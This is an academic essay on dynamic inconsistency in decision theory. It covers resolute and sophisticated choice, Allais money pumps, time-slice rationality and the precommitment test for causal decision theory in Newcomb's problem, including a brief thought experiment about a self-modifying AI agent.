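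The obvious reply is that she is acting against her present preference. She could watch a second episode and wants to, and the only thing against it is a decision she made half an hour ago. Critics object that this lets the past govern the present. If practical rationality means choosing well by one's preferences, it is hard to see why preferences she no longer has should count.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a more basic difficulty. The argument for resoluteness requires a way of deliberating that is best according to the agent's own preferences, but those preferences change. At the start of the break, the best procedure makes her stop after one episode, but once she has watched it, the best procedure lets her watch a second. Gauthier's test compares one episode with none, and she ranks that pair the same way throughout, but her ranking of one episode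 against two changes.

A defender might say that her momentary preference misrepresents what she really wants. Perhaps she has wanted to finish her work all along and the craving distorts her judgment. Then stopping is rational simply because it gets her what she wants, and she hardly needs a special theory of resolute choice. I find this the most damaging part of the objection, but it doesn't apply when the agent's preferences stay the same, and those are the cases that matter for testing a decision theory.

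### Promises and threats

In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she qualifies, the money will be in her account by morning, and she needn't drink the toxin to keep it. Her preferences are stable throughout, since she would always accept a day's illness for a million dollars and never wants to be ill for nothing. But by the afternoon she has nothing to gain by drinking, and because she can foresee this at midnight, she may be unable to form the intention.

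Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to adopt the plan, she should drink. By Gauthier's test she is far better off, because without the resolution she would not have the million. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd and count it against resoluteness. Michael Bratman, who also defends sticking to plans, relies partly on whether the agent will regret abandoning them. Regret gives the television viewer a reason to keep the resolution, but it gives no reason to drink the toxin, because someone who skips it and keeps the million has nothing to regret.

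Promises between two people can have the same structure. In an example from David Hume, two farmers could each use the other's help with the harvest, and one field ripens first. The first farmer would gain from sincerely promising to return the other's help, but once his crop is in, he would do better to break the promise. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone, although both would prefer to help each other.

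A threat is a plan to punish someone even at a loss to oneself, such as Alice's plan to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose Bob would gain 100 dollars from stealing, and a beating is as bad for him as losing 300. If he is sure that Alice would retaliate, he leaves her alone, since stealing would leave him 200 dollars worse off. Alice then loses nothing by her threat, because she doesn't have to carry it out. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

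Bob never steals in this equilibrium, but subgame perfection excludes it because retaliating would not be Alice's best reply if he did. Bob reasons backwards, expects her to let the theft go, and steals. A sophisticated chooser uses the same method to predict their own later choices. Economists also make the comparison in reverse, treating one person's successive selves as players in a game.

Gauthier's test gives different answers for the farmer and Alice. The farmer does better by making and keeping his promise than by never making it, so he should keep it. If Bob steals despite Alice's threat and she carries it out, she ends up losing 150 dollars, whereas she would have lost only 100 if she had never made the threat. Under the test, she therefore doesn't have to carry it out, and if Bob knows she uses the test, he has no reason to fear the threat. A chooser who always follows the original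 plan would still carry it out.

### Deciding when to stop

Working backwards has to start from a last choice point. Suppose a savings bond pays 100 dollars if its owner cashes it today, 170 tomorrow or 330 the day after, when it expires. She discounts hyperbolically, again with $k = 1$. Today the three payments are worth 100, 85 and 110 to her, so her best plan is to wait two days. But tomorrow the 330 dollars will be a day away and worth only 165 to her, so she will cash the bond for 170.

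If she is naive, she plans to wait for the 330 but ends up taking the 170. If she is sophisticated, she knows that waiting will get her only the 170, worth 85 today, so she takes the 100 at once. If she is resolute, she plans to wait for the 330 and does.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, give everyday examples, such as a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow. With finitely many dates, a sophisticated planner finds the solution by working backward from the last date, comparing stopping at each date with waiting until a later self will stop. With infinitely many dates, or in continuous time, Jin and Yang report that no definition of a solution is widely accepted.

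One approach, based on the economist Robert Pollak's work on Strotz's problem, divides continuous time into short steps, solves the problem backwards and then makes the steps shorter. Nobody has shown in general that the answers converge to the same limit for every way of dividing the time. Jin and Yang propose a definition that doesn't use steps. It requires that the agent not want to stop before the chosen time, and that any plan to wait longer include a moment when she would rather stop immediately than wait for any later time the plan allows. Their solution can differ from the classical one, so even two careful accounts of sophistication may give different stopping times for the same agent.

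## Why inconsistency is held against a decision theory

Strotz saw nothing irrational in a man who drops yesterday's plan because he no longer likes it. Many decision theorists disagree, and most of their arguments are about how inconsistency harms the agent. An inconsistent agent may lose money to anyone who understands how she chooses, pay to bind herself to plans that other people can follow without being bound, or want to replace her whole way of deciding. Another argument is that a theory of rational choice shouldn't give two answers to the same question, even if inconsistency does no harm.

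### The Allais gambles and the two pennies

In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way no expected utility maximiser could. Yudkowsky uses a version with convenient numbers, in which the agent chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Prize in dollars | Probability of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 33/34 |
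| B | 2,400 | certain |
| C | 2,500 | 33/100 |
| D | 2,400 | 34/100 |

Many people prefer a sure 2,400 (B) to a 33/34 chance of 2,500 (A), but prefer a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 (C) to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 (D). Each preference looks sensible by itself. Risking a sure 2,400 for another 100 seems unwise, but if you will probably win nothing anyway, giving up one percentage point for the larger prize seems reasonable. The two preferences are hard to reconcile, though, because C is a 34 per cent chance of playing A (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33) and D is a 34 per cent chance of getting B.

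No utility function fits both preferences. Someone who prefers B to A must have

$$u(2400) > \tfrac{33}{34}\,u(2500) + \tfrac{1}{34}\,u(0)$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding $0.66\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0)$$

which means that D is better than C. Since this holds for every $u$, it is no defence to say that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot of them, as *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2008) points out.

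To turn the pattern into a dynamic inconsistency, Yudkowsky plays the game in stages. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at five past twelve, he looks at a switch. If it is set to Y, he pays the agent 2,400 dollars. If it is set to X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her 2,500 dollars unless it shows 34. Before noon, X amounts to C and Y to D. The switch starts at Y, and the agent, who prefers C, pays a penny to move it to X. The hundred-sided die then shows 12, so the game continues. Now X amounts to A and Y to B, which she prefers, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

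She has paid two pennies and the switch is back where it started. If the die had ended the game, she would have lost only the first penny, but either way she ends up poorer than if she had left the switch alone. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and illustrates it with a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and 100 dollars, pays a dollar for each of three trades, and ends up with C and 97 dollars.

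The argument from exploitation has two premises. The first is that a rational agent who can see a whole series of offers in advance won't pay to end up with what she already had. The second is that an agent who plans one thing and then chooses another will make such a payment if someone arranges the right offers. How much she loses matters less than the fact that she knew what all the offers would be before she paid anything.

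But the second premise is true only of naive choosers. One commenter on *The Allais Paradox* says he would never pay the first penny, because he knows he would pay to move the switch back. He reasons backwards, as a sophisticated chooser does: paying now would get him D minus a penny or two, and not paying would get him D. Ordinary foresight is therefore enough to avoid losing money on the Allais switch, though defenders of money pumps have designed others that work even on people with foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites several for circular preferences like the computer owner's.

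Foresight isn't enough to get the agent what she wants. Before noon she prefers C to D and could buy C for a penny, but she ends up with D because she can't trust herself to leave the switch at X.

### What the argument takes for granted

Psychologists later treated the Allais paradox as an example of human error, but Mongin (2018) argues from the record of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais offered it as an argument about how a rational person chooses. On this view, the rule that the preferences in the paradox violate is at fault.

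That rule is the independence axiom. It requires an agent who prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble that gives her X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The Allais preferences violate it, where $p$ is 0.34 and Z is winning nothing. Hammond, whose drug example came up earlier, defended the axiom in 1988 with an argument about decision trees.

Take an agent who prefers X to Y, and put her in a tree where she has a probability $p$ of reaching a choice between them and otherwise receives Z. Separability requires her to judge the later choice as if it stood alone, so if she reaches it, she chooses X. Dynamic consistency requires her to approve of that choice at the start, so she prefers the plan "X if I get there" to the plan "Y if I get there". A third assumption, the reduction of compound gambles, requires her to value a plan exactly as she would value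 a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. She therefore prefers

$$p\,X + (1-p)\,Z \quad \text{to} \quad p\,Y + (1-p)\,Z$$

and this is the independence axiom.

Someone who likes the axiom can read this argument as a proof of it, but someone with the Allais preferences can reject the conclusion by giving up just one of the premises.

If she gives up dynamic consistency, she pays the two pennies, or foresees that she would and settles for D. If she gives up separability, she pays one penny before noon and leaves the switch at X afterwards, although she would take the sure 2,400 if offered the same choice on its own. She gets what she paid for, and nobody can pump money from her. McClennen's (1990) resolute chooser acts this way.

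The economist Mark Machina also rejected separability, in 1989, using the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then asks for another, since his mother has just said that she prefers tosses to outright gifts. She refuses because he has had his chance, which seems rational. Her preference took that chance into account from the start, so she isn't sticking to a plan she has stopped liking, as the resolute television viewer must. Separability would require her to disregard the son's chance once the toss is over.

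The reduction assumption is the least obvious of the three. Some commenters on *The Allais Paradox* say that certainty has value in itself, and one shows that a large enough bonus for certainty removes the conflict between the two inequalities. In the staged game, an agent who leaves the switch at Y will be certain of her 2,400 at five past twelve if she wins the die roll. If she values that feeling then, she should also count it before noon, and it may be reason enough to leave the switch at Y. She is then consistent and loses nothing, though she no longer treats the staged game as equivalent to a single roll with the same odds, because only the staged game gives her a chance to feel certain.

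So the two pennies don't show that everyone with the Allais preferences is irrational. They are even less use against CDT or EDT, whose followers maximise expected utility and never have these preferences. When they are inconsistent, the cause must be something else, perhaps a failure of the derivation's assumption that $p$ is the same whatever the agent would choose later. This assumption holds for a die but not for the driver in the desert, because the traveller's chance of reaching the city depends on what he would do there. He can accept independence, separability and reduction and still act against the plan he would have chosen.

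### Paying for ropes

The sophisticated Allais chooser can still get C if somebody offers to glue the switch at X. If the glue costs five dollars and she thinks C is worth that much more than D, she buys it. Another agent, who prefers A to B as well as C to D, moves the switch for a penny and needs no glue. Both play the same game and end up with the same gamble, but the first has spent five dollars to stop herself from moving the switch later.

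The argument from waste starts from the premise that a theory of rational choice should serve the agent's aims, whatever they are. If she has to buy a commitment under one theory that she wouldn't need under another, and the commitment brings her nothing else, the first theory serves her aims less well. McClennen used this argument in favour of resolute choosers, who don't pay for commitments. Yudkowsky says it is better still not to need resoluteness, because that spares the agent the mental effort.

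McClennen also described a two-player case that is closer to Newcomb's problem. Row moves first and either trusts Column or guards against her. Column sees his move and then either holds back or takes advantage of him.

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row guards | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Suppose Row chooses whether to trust Column or guard against her, and Column then chooses whether to hold back or take advantage. Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and guards, so both get 2, although both would prefer that he trust her and she hold back. If Column can bind herself to hold back, at a loss of 0.2, she gets 2.8. If Row could trust her without the binding, she would get 3. McClennen blames Column for the worse outcome. Row guards only because he expects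 her to take advantage, and he would do better to trust her if she were going to hold back.

A causal decision theorist can accept every number here and deny that Column is inconsistent. The Allais chooser buys glue because she expects to change her mind, but Column expects no such change. Both when she buys the binding and when she moves, she would rather take advantage of a trusting Row than hold back. She buys the binding to gain Row's trust, and people often have to spend money to influence others. A purely mental resolution would be enough for the Allais chooser, but if Column resolved to hold back without Row knowing, he would guard and she would get 1, her worst result.

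Yudkowsky grants part of this. He says that a need to pay for commitment counts against an agent only in problems that have time-invariance, meaning that the same act brings the same outcome whenever the agent decided on it. If people who decide early do better than people who perform the same act on the spur of the moment, nobody should criticise them for paying to decide early. Column's game may well fail this condition, because Row may need to see proof of her commitment. The Allais game meets it, because an agent who leaves the switch at X faces the same dice whether she decided to do so at eleven or at five past twelve.

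The restriction makes the argument from waste much more plausible, but it also shifts the dispute to which problems are time-invariant. Yudkowsky compares only the outcomes that early and late deciders get. A causal theorist may think it also matters whether a decision causes its outcome, and would then count fewer problems as time-invariant.

### An agent that could rewrite itself

An AI that can edit its own source code can commit itself to a future choice more easily than a person, who needs some external means of doing so. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky 2008) argues that an AI built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take one as soon as it considered that it might meet the predictor. By its own causal reasoning, if the predictor is never wrong, it will get a million dollars if it rewrites its program and 1,000 dollars if it doesn't.

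In the later paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. (The woman with the bad bet was reflectively inconsistent in a different sense, since she only regretted an earlier act.) Every dynamically inconsistent agent fits this description, because she wishes her later self would decide differently. According to the argument from instability, a theory that recommends its own replacement can't be the correct account of rational choice.

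In response to the 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that Newcomb's problem still seemed to him "just a simple example of time inconsistency". He gave punishment as a more familiar example, since people would like to commit to it in advance, as Alice did with Bob, but would rather skip it once the harm is done. Yudkowsky answered that in his own decision theory "dynamic inconsistency is Always Wrong", partly because it always implies an agent that is unstable under reflection. On punishment, he replied that an agent that could modify itself would change so that it no longer preferred to skip the punishment.

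The two men hardly disagreed about what happens in Newcomb's problem. Economists see time inconsistency as common in ordinary situations and deal with it by finding a way to commit. Yudkowsky wanted to design an agent and saw no reason to build in a conflict that the agent would remove at the first opportunity.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent left to remove the conflict itself would do it badly, so its designer still has reason to worry. He had worked out that a causal agent started on 11 July 2018 would, roughly, rewrite itself to treat Newcomb-like problems in a new way if they arose from causal contact with it after that date, and would go on reasoning causally about all the others. The rewriting could affect only later predictions, so the agent would have no causal reason to change its behaviour for earlier ones. The resulting agent is stable, but it keeps the preferences of one arbitrary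 day for ever. This seems to me a better argument than the bare complaint about instability, because the objection is to what the agent would become and doesn't depend on treating the wish to change as a fault.

The bare complaint has a serious difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself illustrated. A superintelligence shows a mother two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. Taking box A to save the child won't work, since the superintelligence can read her thoughts. If she could rewrite herself to choose alphabetically for that one hour, she certainly should. Yet nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than considering the consequences.

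Yudkowsky restricts the argument to problems in which all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, however they reached that decision. This excludes the alphabetical box but, he thinks, not Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards everyone it expects to take one box, including people who would do it for silly reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a story of Derek Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drag that makes him temporarily irrational. He reels about the room telling the robber to go ahead, and the robber sees that threats are useless and has every reason to leave. Philosophers usually take the story to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, so wanting to be rid of one's rationality needn't discredit rationality. But the robber cares only about what Moe will do under threat,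 not how he decides, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky's standard. Moe wouldn't have needed the drug if his way of deciding ignored such threats.

Causal theorists also deny that wishing to be different amounts to criticizing oneself. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes the philosopher James Joyce on Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce says Rachel can admit that she wishes she were like Irene, but she envies Irene's options, since Irene had a million waiting for her and Rachel never did. He thinks Rachel was right to take the thousand, given what was waiting for her. Yudkowsky replies that envying Irene's genes would be reasonable if the predictor rewarded genes, but here Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel could have made too.

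Stability doesn't prove much in a theory's favour either. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that follows causal decision theory and is so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade it to rewrite itself. It is reflectively consistent only because it values its way of deciding for its own sake, and any theory could pass the test that way. He also admitted in 2010 that he knew of no formal method for comparing the expected utility of whole decision procedures, and that one could only work through particular problems.

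### Two answers to one question

None of these costs would matter to an agent who never met a clever bookmaker, a rope seller or a predictor, but the remaining argument is meant to apply to her too. Its premise is that what an agent should do depends on her information, her aims and her options. Suppose these are the same when she makes the plan and when she carries it out, apart from differences the plan already covers. Then a theory that recommends the plan and later recommends against it gives conflicting answers to the same question, so at least one of them is wrong.

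Yudkowsky compared dynamic inconsistency to inconsistent arithmetic in the discussion that followed his exchange with Hanson. Two and two can't make four in Dallas and three in Minneapolis, and he didn't see why a difference in time should excuse inconsistency if a difference in place doesn't. He added that one has to check that the agent hasn't learned anything and doesn't have selfish aims tied to the present moment. The hyperbolic discounter fails this check because she wants money soon, and which days count as "soon" depends on the current date.

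A causal theorist can also say that which plan to choose and which act to choose are separate questions, as in the desert case. A more radical reply is that the one who plans and the one who acts are, or effectively are, two different people.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends this view, which he calls time-slice rationality. Lenman quotes its two central claims in *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that every requirement of rationality is synchronic, meaning it concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together at a single time. The second is that beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* (2015) motivates the view with puzzle cases about personal identity over time, and with the idea that what it is rational for you to think depends on your own perspective.

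If Hedden is right, the whisky drinker's Tuesday self and Wednesday self are like two neighbours who disagree about whisky. One neighbour's opinion may be wrong, but the disagreement itself doesn't make either of them irrational. This also weakens the arguments that inconsistency leaves an agent worse off. When David Hume's two farmers fail to help each other, both end up worse off, but game theorists don't usually conclude that either farmer reasoned badly. Likewise, if a series of selves loses two pennies through trades that each self liked, no single self need have made a mistake. DiGiovanni rejects dynamic consistency on these grounds and treats time-slice rationality as a standard for what winning means. If so, we can't use the principle that "rational agents should win" to decide the question until we know whether the winner is the person now or the person over her whole life.

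Hedden's view requires him to give up conditionalisation, because that rule tells an agent how her degrees of belief today should fit with those she had yesterday. He would replace it with a requirement on what she believes at a single time. Anyone who tests decision theories by assuming that the agent conditionalises is therefore assuming something Hedden denies.

Hedden's critics have mostly attacked the claim that there are no requirements over time at all. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that such requirements govern processes such as reasoning. Somebody working through a long proof can go wrong in how she moves from one step to the next, even if her beliefs at each moment look orderly. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, defends a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. If you have decided to spend May in Rome,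 you ought at some point to work out how to get there. Hedden has conceded that reasoning may have rules of its own, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on a person at a particular time.

Even if the critics are right, they would have shown only that Hedden's general claim is too strong. A duty to reason in good order, or to book the flight to Rome, is very different from a duty to carry out a plan that you now see reason to abandon, so a defender of dynamic consistency would still have to argue for that particular requirement. The best argument for it is probably the comparison with arithmetic, but this can't persuade anyone who thinks the answer should depend on who is asking and when.

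### When learning itself causes the conflict

Recent work on ambiguity has produced a case that poses a problem for both sides. An agent faces ambiguity when she can't settle on a single probability and works with a range. A cautious agent may then judge each act by its expected value under the least favourable probability in the range. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan 2026) shows that such an agent can follow this rule at every date, update every probability correctly, and still overturn her own plan.

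Yan's smallest example can be put in terms of a retailer choosing between a large and a small order. Demand will be either high or low, and she thinks the probability of high demand is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A large order is worth 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low, while a small order is worth 0.3 either way. Before ordering, she will see a sales signal, which is positive with probability 0.8 if demand is high and 0.2 if it is low. What should she plan to order if the signal is positive?

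She can conditionalise each probability in her range. The lower end becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.632$$

and the upper end becomes about 0.903. Under the least favourable of these probabilities, the large order is worth 0.632 − 0.368, or about 0.26. The small one is worth 0.3, so she plans to place the small order.

When the positive signal arrives, she does what many statistical systems do with new data and builds a new range, from 0.7 to 0.9, around her new best estimate of 0.8. At 0.7 the large order is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, so she places it. If she could have signed a contract in advance for each possible signal, she would have committed to the small order instead.

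Her attitude to money and to caution is the same throughout, and she foresaw the signal, but her range has changed. Conditionalising multiplies the odds at both ends of the range by the same factor, here 4, so the odds at the top stay about 5.4 times the odds at the bottom. In the fresh range they are only about 3.9 times as high, so she has become more confident than correctly updating her earlier range would allow.

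Keeping the updated range would have made the retailer stick to her plan, but if she always keeps it, the ratio will stay at 5.4 however many signals she sees. Yan proves more generally that, if the possible evidence is varied enough, an agent can't have all three of a genuine range of probabilities, updated ranges that always agree with her earlier ones, and a range that closes in on the truth. Yan proposes rules for rebuilding the range that preserve agreement, but doesn't claim that closing in on the truth is bad. A retailer who wants her range to narrow as the sales figures come in has to accept that, for some orders, she will overrule a plan she had thought through.

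## The precommitment test, and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem usually begins with the boxes already full or empty, so there is no earlier advice to compare with the advice at the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a common way round this, which it credits to Gauthier and Meacham. One imagines the agent before she faces the problem and asks what she would have wanted to commit to. This earlier point can be hypothetical, and nobody needs to have offered her a commitment, because the question is what her theory would have recommended if somebody had.

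As a procedure, the test has five steps:

1. Establish when the predictor makes its prediction, and choose a moment before that.
2. Suppose that at this moment the agent can fix her later act irrevocably and at no cost. Work out which act the theory would have her fix.
3. Suppose instead that she has fixed nothing. Work out which act the theory recommends once she is standing in front of the boxes.
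4. Check that she wants the same things at both times, that she has learned nothing she hadn't allowed for, and that each combination of act and box contents still pays the same.
5. Compare the two acts. If they differ and step 4 turned up no relevant change, the theory fails.

The commitment has to be irrevocable because otherwise the answer in step 2 would depend on whether she trusts herself to keep it. It has to be free because any theory would recommend against committing if the price were high enough.

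### Monday and Wednesday

Suppose a woman who follows CDT hears on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that the boxes will be ready on Wednesday. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who have committed themselves and about people who haven't.

If she commits on Monday to taking one box, her commitment will very probably cause the predictor to put the million in, so it is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000 dollars. If she doesn't commit, she knows that she will take both boxes on Wednesday and that the predictor will probably foresee it, so she can expect 11,000 dollars. CDT therefore recommends the commitment, and she would pay up to 979,000 dollars for it. EDT favoured taking one box by the same margin when she was choosing between the boxes. The margins match because she can still affect the prediction on Monday, so CDT's calculation fully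 includes the link between her act and the contents of the box.

On Wednesday, if she has fixed nothing, she is 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty, and nothing she does will fill it. These are the values of her options in dollars under CDT:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on Monday | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Chosen on Wednesday | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The value of taking both boxes stays the same, while the value of taking one falls by 980,000. If she committed on Monday, she would pay up to 1,000 dollars on Wednesday to get out of the commitment, provided the predictor couldn't have foreseen the offer.

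In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent who can buy a binding contract for 300,000 dollars. An agent who follows CDT signs only if the prediction has not yet been made. With the figures above, signing on Monday would leave her with 690,000 dollars on average. Signing on Wednesday would cost her the fee and the thousand dollars in the clear box, for no gain.

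She seems to have no excuse under step 4. She cares only about money on both days. By Wednesday she has learned that the predictor has made its prediction, as she expected, but she still doesn't know what the prediction is. The four possible payoffs haven't changed. But she can no longer affect the prediction, and causal theorists think this is the change that matters.

### The causal reply

A causal theorist can deny that the woman has reversed any preference. On Monday she preferred 1,001,000 dollars to 1,000,000, and 1,000 to nothing, and she has the same preferences on Wednesday. She wanted to commit herself on Monday because, although she would then have to leave the thousand behind, the commitment would make the predictor put in the million. If she leaves the thousand behind on Wednesday without having committed herself, she loses a thousand dollars and gets nothing for it. "Take one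 box" therefore describes acts with different effects on the two days, and she can consistently want one and not the other. Yudkowsky states this reply in full before answering it, and has the causal theorist conclude that the reversal is an illusion.

McClennen's game between Row and Column shows commitment working in this way without a mysterious predictor. Column's payoffs have the same order as the Newcomb agent's:

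| | Row trusts, or the million is there | Row guards, or the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Column holds back | 3 (Row gets 4) | 1 (Row gets 3) |
| Column takes advantage | 4 (Row gets 1) | 2 (Row gets 2) |
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In both problems, the second act is better whatever the other party does, and the other party's move affects one's payoff more than one's own move does. Column binds herself only to win Row's trust, and at every point she would rather take advantage of it. Similarly, a tenant who pays a deposit to get the keys would rather keep the money, both when he pays and a year later, and nobody thinks he has contradicted himself.

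The analogy isn't perfect, because a private resolution does nothing for Column. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies the agent closely enough for a private resolution to work, so she needs no contract or witness. But her resolution still works by influencing the predictor, whereas Ulysses' ropes would have held him just as well if nobody had known about them.

Column could also make a better commitment than the one McClennen gives her. Yudkowsky points out that she should resolve to hold back only if Row trusts her, so that if he guards anyway she gets 2 instead of 1. The agent in Newcomb's problem can't make this kind of conditional commitment because she can't see into the opaque box. She can if both boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) values a commitment to take one box if the million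 is there at 990,010 dollars. The extra ten dollars come from the 1 per cent of cases in which the predictor is wrong and she can take the thousand.

### Does it matter when she decides?

Yudkowsky answers the causal reply by arguing that Newcomb's problem is time-invariant. The predictor foresees last-minute choices as reliably as old resolutions, so the same act brings the same outcome whenever the agent decided on it. A wish to commit early therefore counts against a theory in this problem. Suppose a hundred people commit on Monday to taking one box, and another hundred arrive undecided on Wednesday and take one box. About 99 people in each group get the million. The second group paid nothing for this result, which the CDT agent would have paid 979,000 dollars to secure.

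Causal theorists object that this argument assumes its conclusion. The people who committed themselves on Monday caused the million to be there, while the others only received it. If rational choice is about causing good outcomes, the two groups did different things, even though their winnings look alike.

The protest can be made more exact by separating two readings of "the same outcome whenever she decided". The first compares the two groups, and gives Yudkowsky's result. The second asks what would happen to a particular agent if she decided at a different time. Suppose a CDT agent has committed to nothing by Wednesday. If she had committed to one box on Monday, the box would probably be full. If she takes one box now, she will probably get nothing, so by her own reckoning the timing is worth 980,000 dollars. The success of the undecided hundred doesn't change her mind, because the predictor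 had nearly always recognised them as one-boxers before they chose, and it has probably not recognised her as one. So whether the problem is time-invariant depends on whether she can infer what would happen if she chose one box from statistics about people who do, and one-boxers and two-boxers have disagreed about that from the start.

Yudkowsky defends his criterion by comparing the two traditional theories. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda, followers of EDT would want to commit early, and they could excuse this by saying that a late choice carries different news from an early one. He thinks that if we reject this excuse when the outcomes are identical, we should reject the causal theorist's excuse too. The comparison has some force, but a causal theorist has a reason to treat the two excuses differently, because she thinks an act is worth doing for its effects and not for its value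 as news. Yudkowsky grants that he has not yet made the case for a definition based purely on outcomes, and he stops pressing the charge of dynamic inconsistency at that point.

Yudkowsky next describes where CDT gets into trouble. He calls a problem action-determined if the only fact about the agent that affects the outcome is what she has actually done. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on what she is going to choose, so somebody can respond to her choice before she makes it. No way of deciding does better than CDT on action-determined problems, and a causal agent never pays to commit herself in them. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. Yudkowsky admits that judging people only by what they have done, as a causal theorist would like, sounds fair. But he objects that the predictor's conduct is a known fact about the situation, and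 that agents who follow a theory that can't take account of it forgo a great deal of money.

### In what sense CDT fails

If we ask the woman only about the later act, she says on both days that she should take both boxes. CDT fails the test only when we ask her on Monday which plan to have.

MacDermott and colleagues have a notation that makes the difference precise. Let $D$ be her act and $\tilde{D}$ her decision rule, meaning whatever it is about her that produces the act. The expression $do(\cdot)$ stands for an outside intervention that sets something to a chosen value and changes nothing except its effects. At the boxes, CDT evaluates

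$$E[U \mid do(D = d)]$$

whereas evaluating a plan in advance amounts to

$$E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$$

Setting the act changes only which boxes she takes, while setting the rule also changes the prediction, because the predictor studies the rule. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant, "updateless CDT", that always uses the second formula and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It makes the same causal assumptions as ordinary CDT. So CDT's verdict on a rule conflicts with its verdict on the act that the rule produces when the rule has a valuable effect that the act lacks. A causal theorist will add that on Wednesday the woman can't choose what her rule was on Tuesday, so only the first formula describes a choice she has.

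It is also slightly misleading to say that CDT recommends one-boxing in advance. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so. But he points out that a committed agent decides nothing at the boxes, because she has turned herself into an automaton that executes her earlier plan. If so, CDT never recommends deciding at the boxes to take just one. It recommends committing to one-boxing before the prediction, and taking both boxes afterwards if she is still free to choose. Schwarz accepts that a rational agent might end up taking one box because she committed herself, but he doesn't think she could rationally decide to.

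Everitt and colleagues define time inconsistency as a planning mistake, in which an agent intends to do one thing but does another because she misjudged her own future choice, even though everything else turned out as she foresaw. By this definition the woman is consistent, because she knows on Monday that she will take both boxes. She is a sophisticated chooser who plans around her later act and buys a contract if she can. The precommitment test is stricter because it compares what she will do with what she would have chosen on Monday if that choice had been binding.

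Some causal decision theorists accept the charge of inconsistency but deny that it matters. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival theory, reports that Burgess and Joyce both regard temporal inconsistency as rational. The paper disputes this, suggesting that if the correct theory makes people poorer, one might have to hide decision theory textbooks from one's family in case they came to accept it. A two-boxer could reply that she might well hide them, but that this would show only that accepting the theory loses people money when a predictor is involved. *Functional Decision Theory* treats a theory's results as evidence of its correctness, and she doesn't, at least where someone rewards people for what they are predicted to choose.

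### If the prediction came first

Now suppose the predictor filled the boxes before the woman was born, after studying her parents, and is still right 99 per cent of the time. A commitment made at any point in her life could not cause the million to be there, and could only lose her the thousand in the clear box. So from her childhood onwards CDT recommends against committing, and when she reaches the boxes it recommends taking both. CDT passes the test because its early and late recommendations agree.

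Passing the test makes her no richer, since people who take both boxes still average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for people who take one. The test therefore can't measure how much money a theory's followers lose to predictors, because that loss is the same here as in the version CDT fails.

A critic can restore the conflict by asking what the agent would have committed to at a hypothetical moment before her birth, given her present aims. CDT would have recommended committing to one box. But step 1 then refers to a time when she could not have received the advice, which makes it harder to argue that CDT has contradicted itself.

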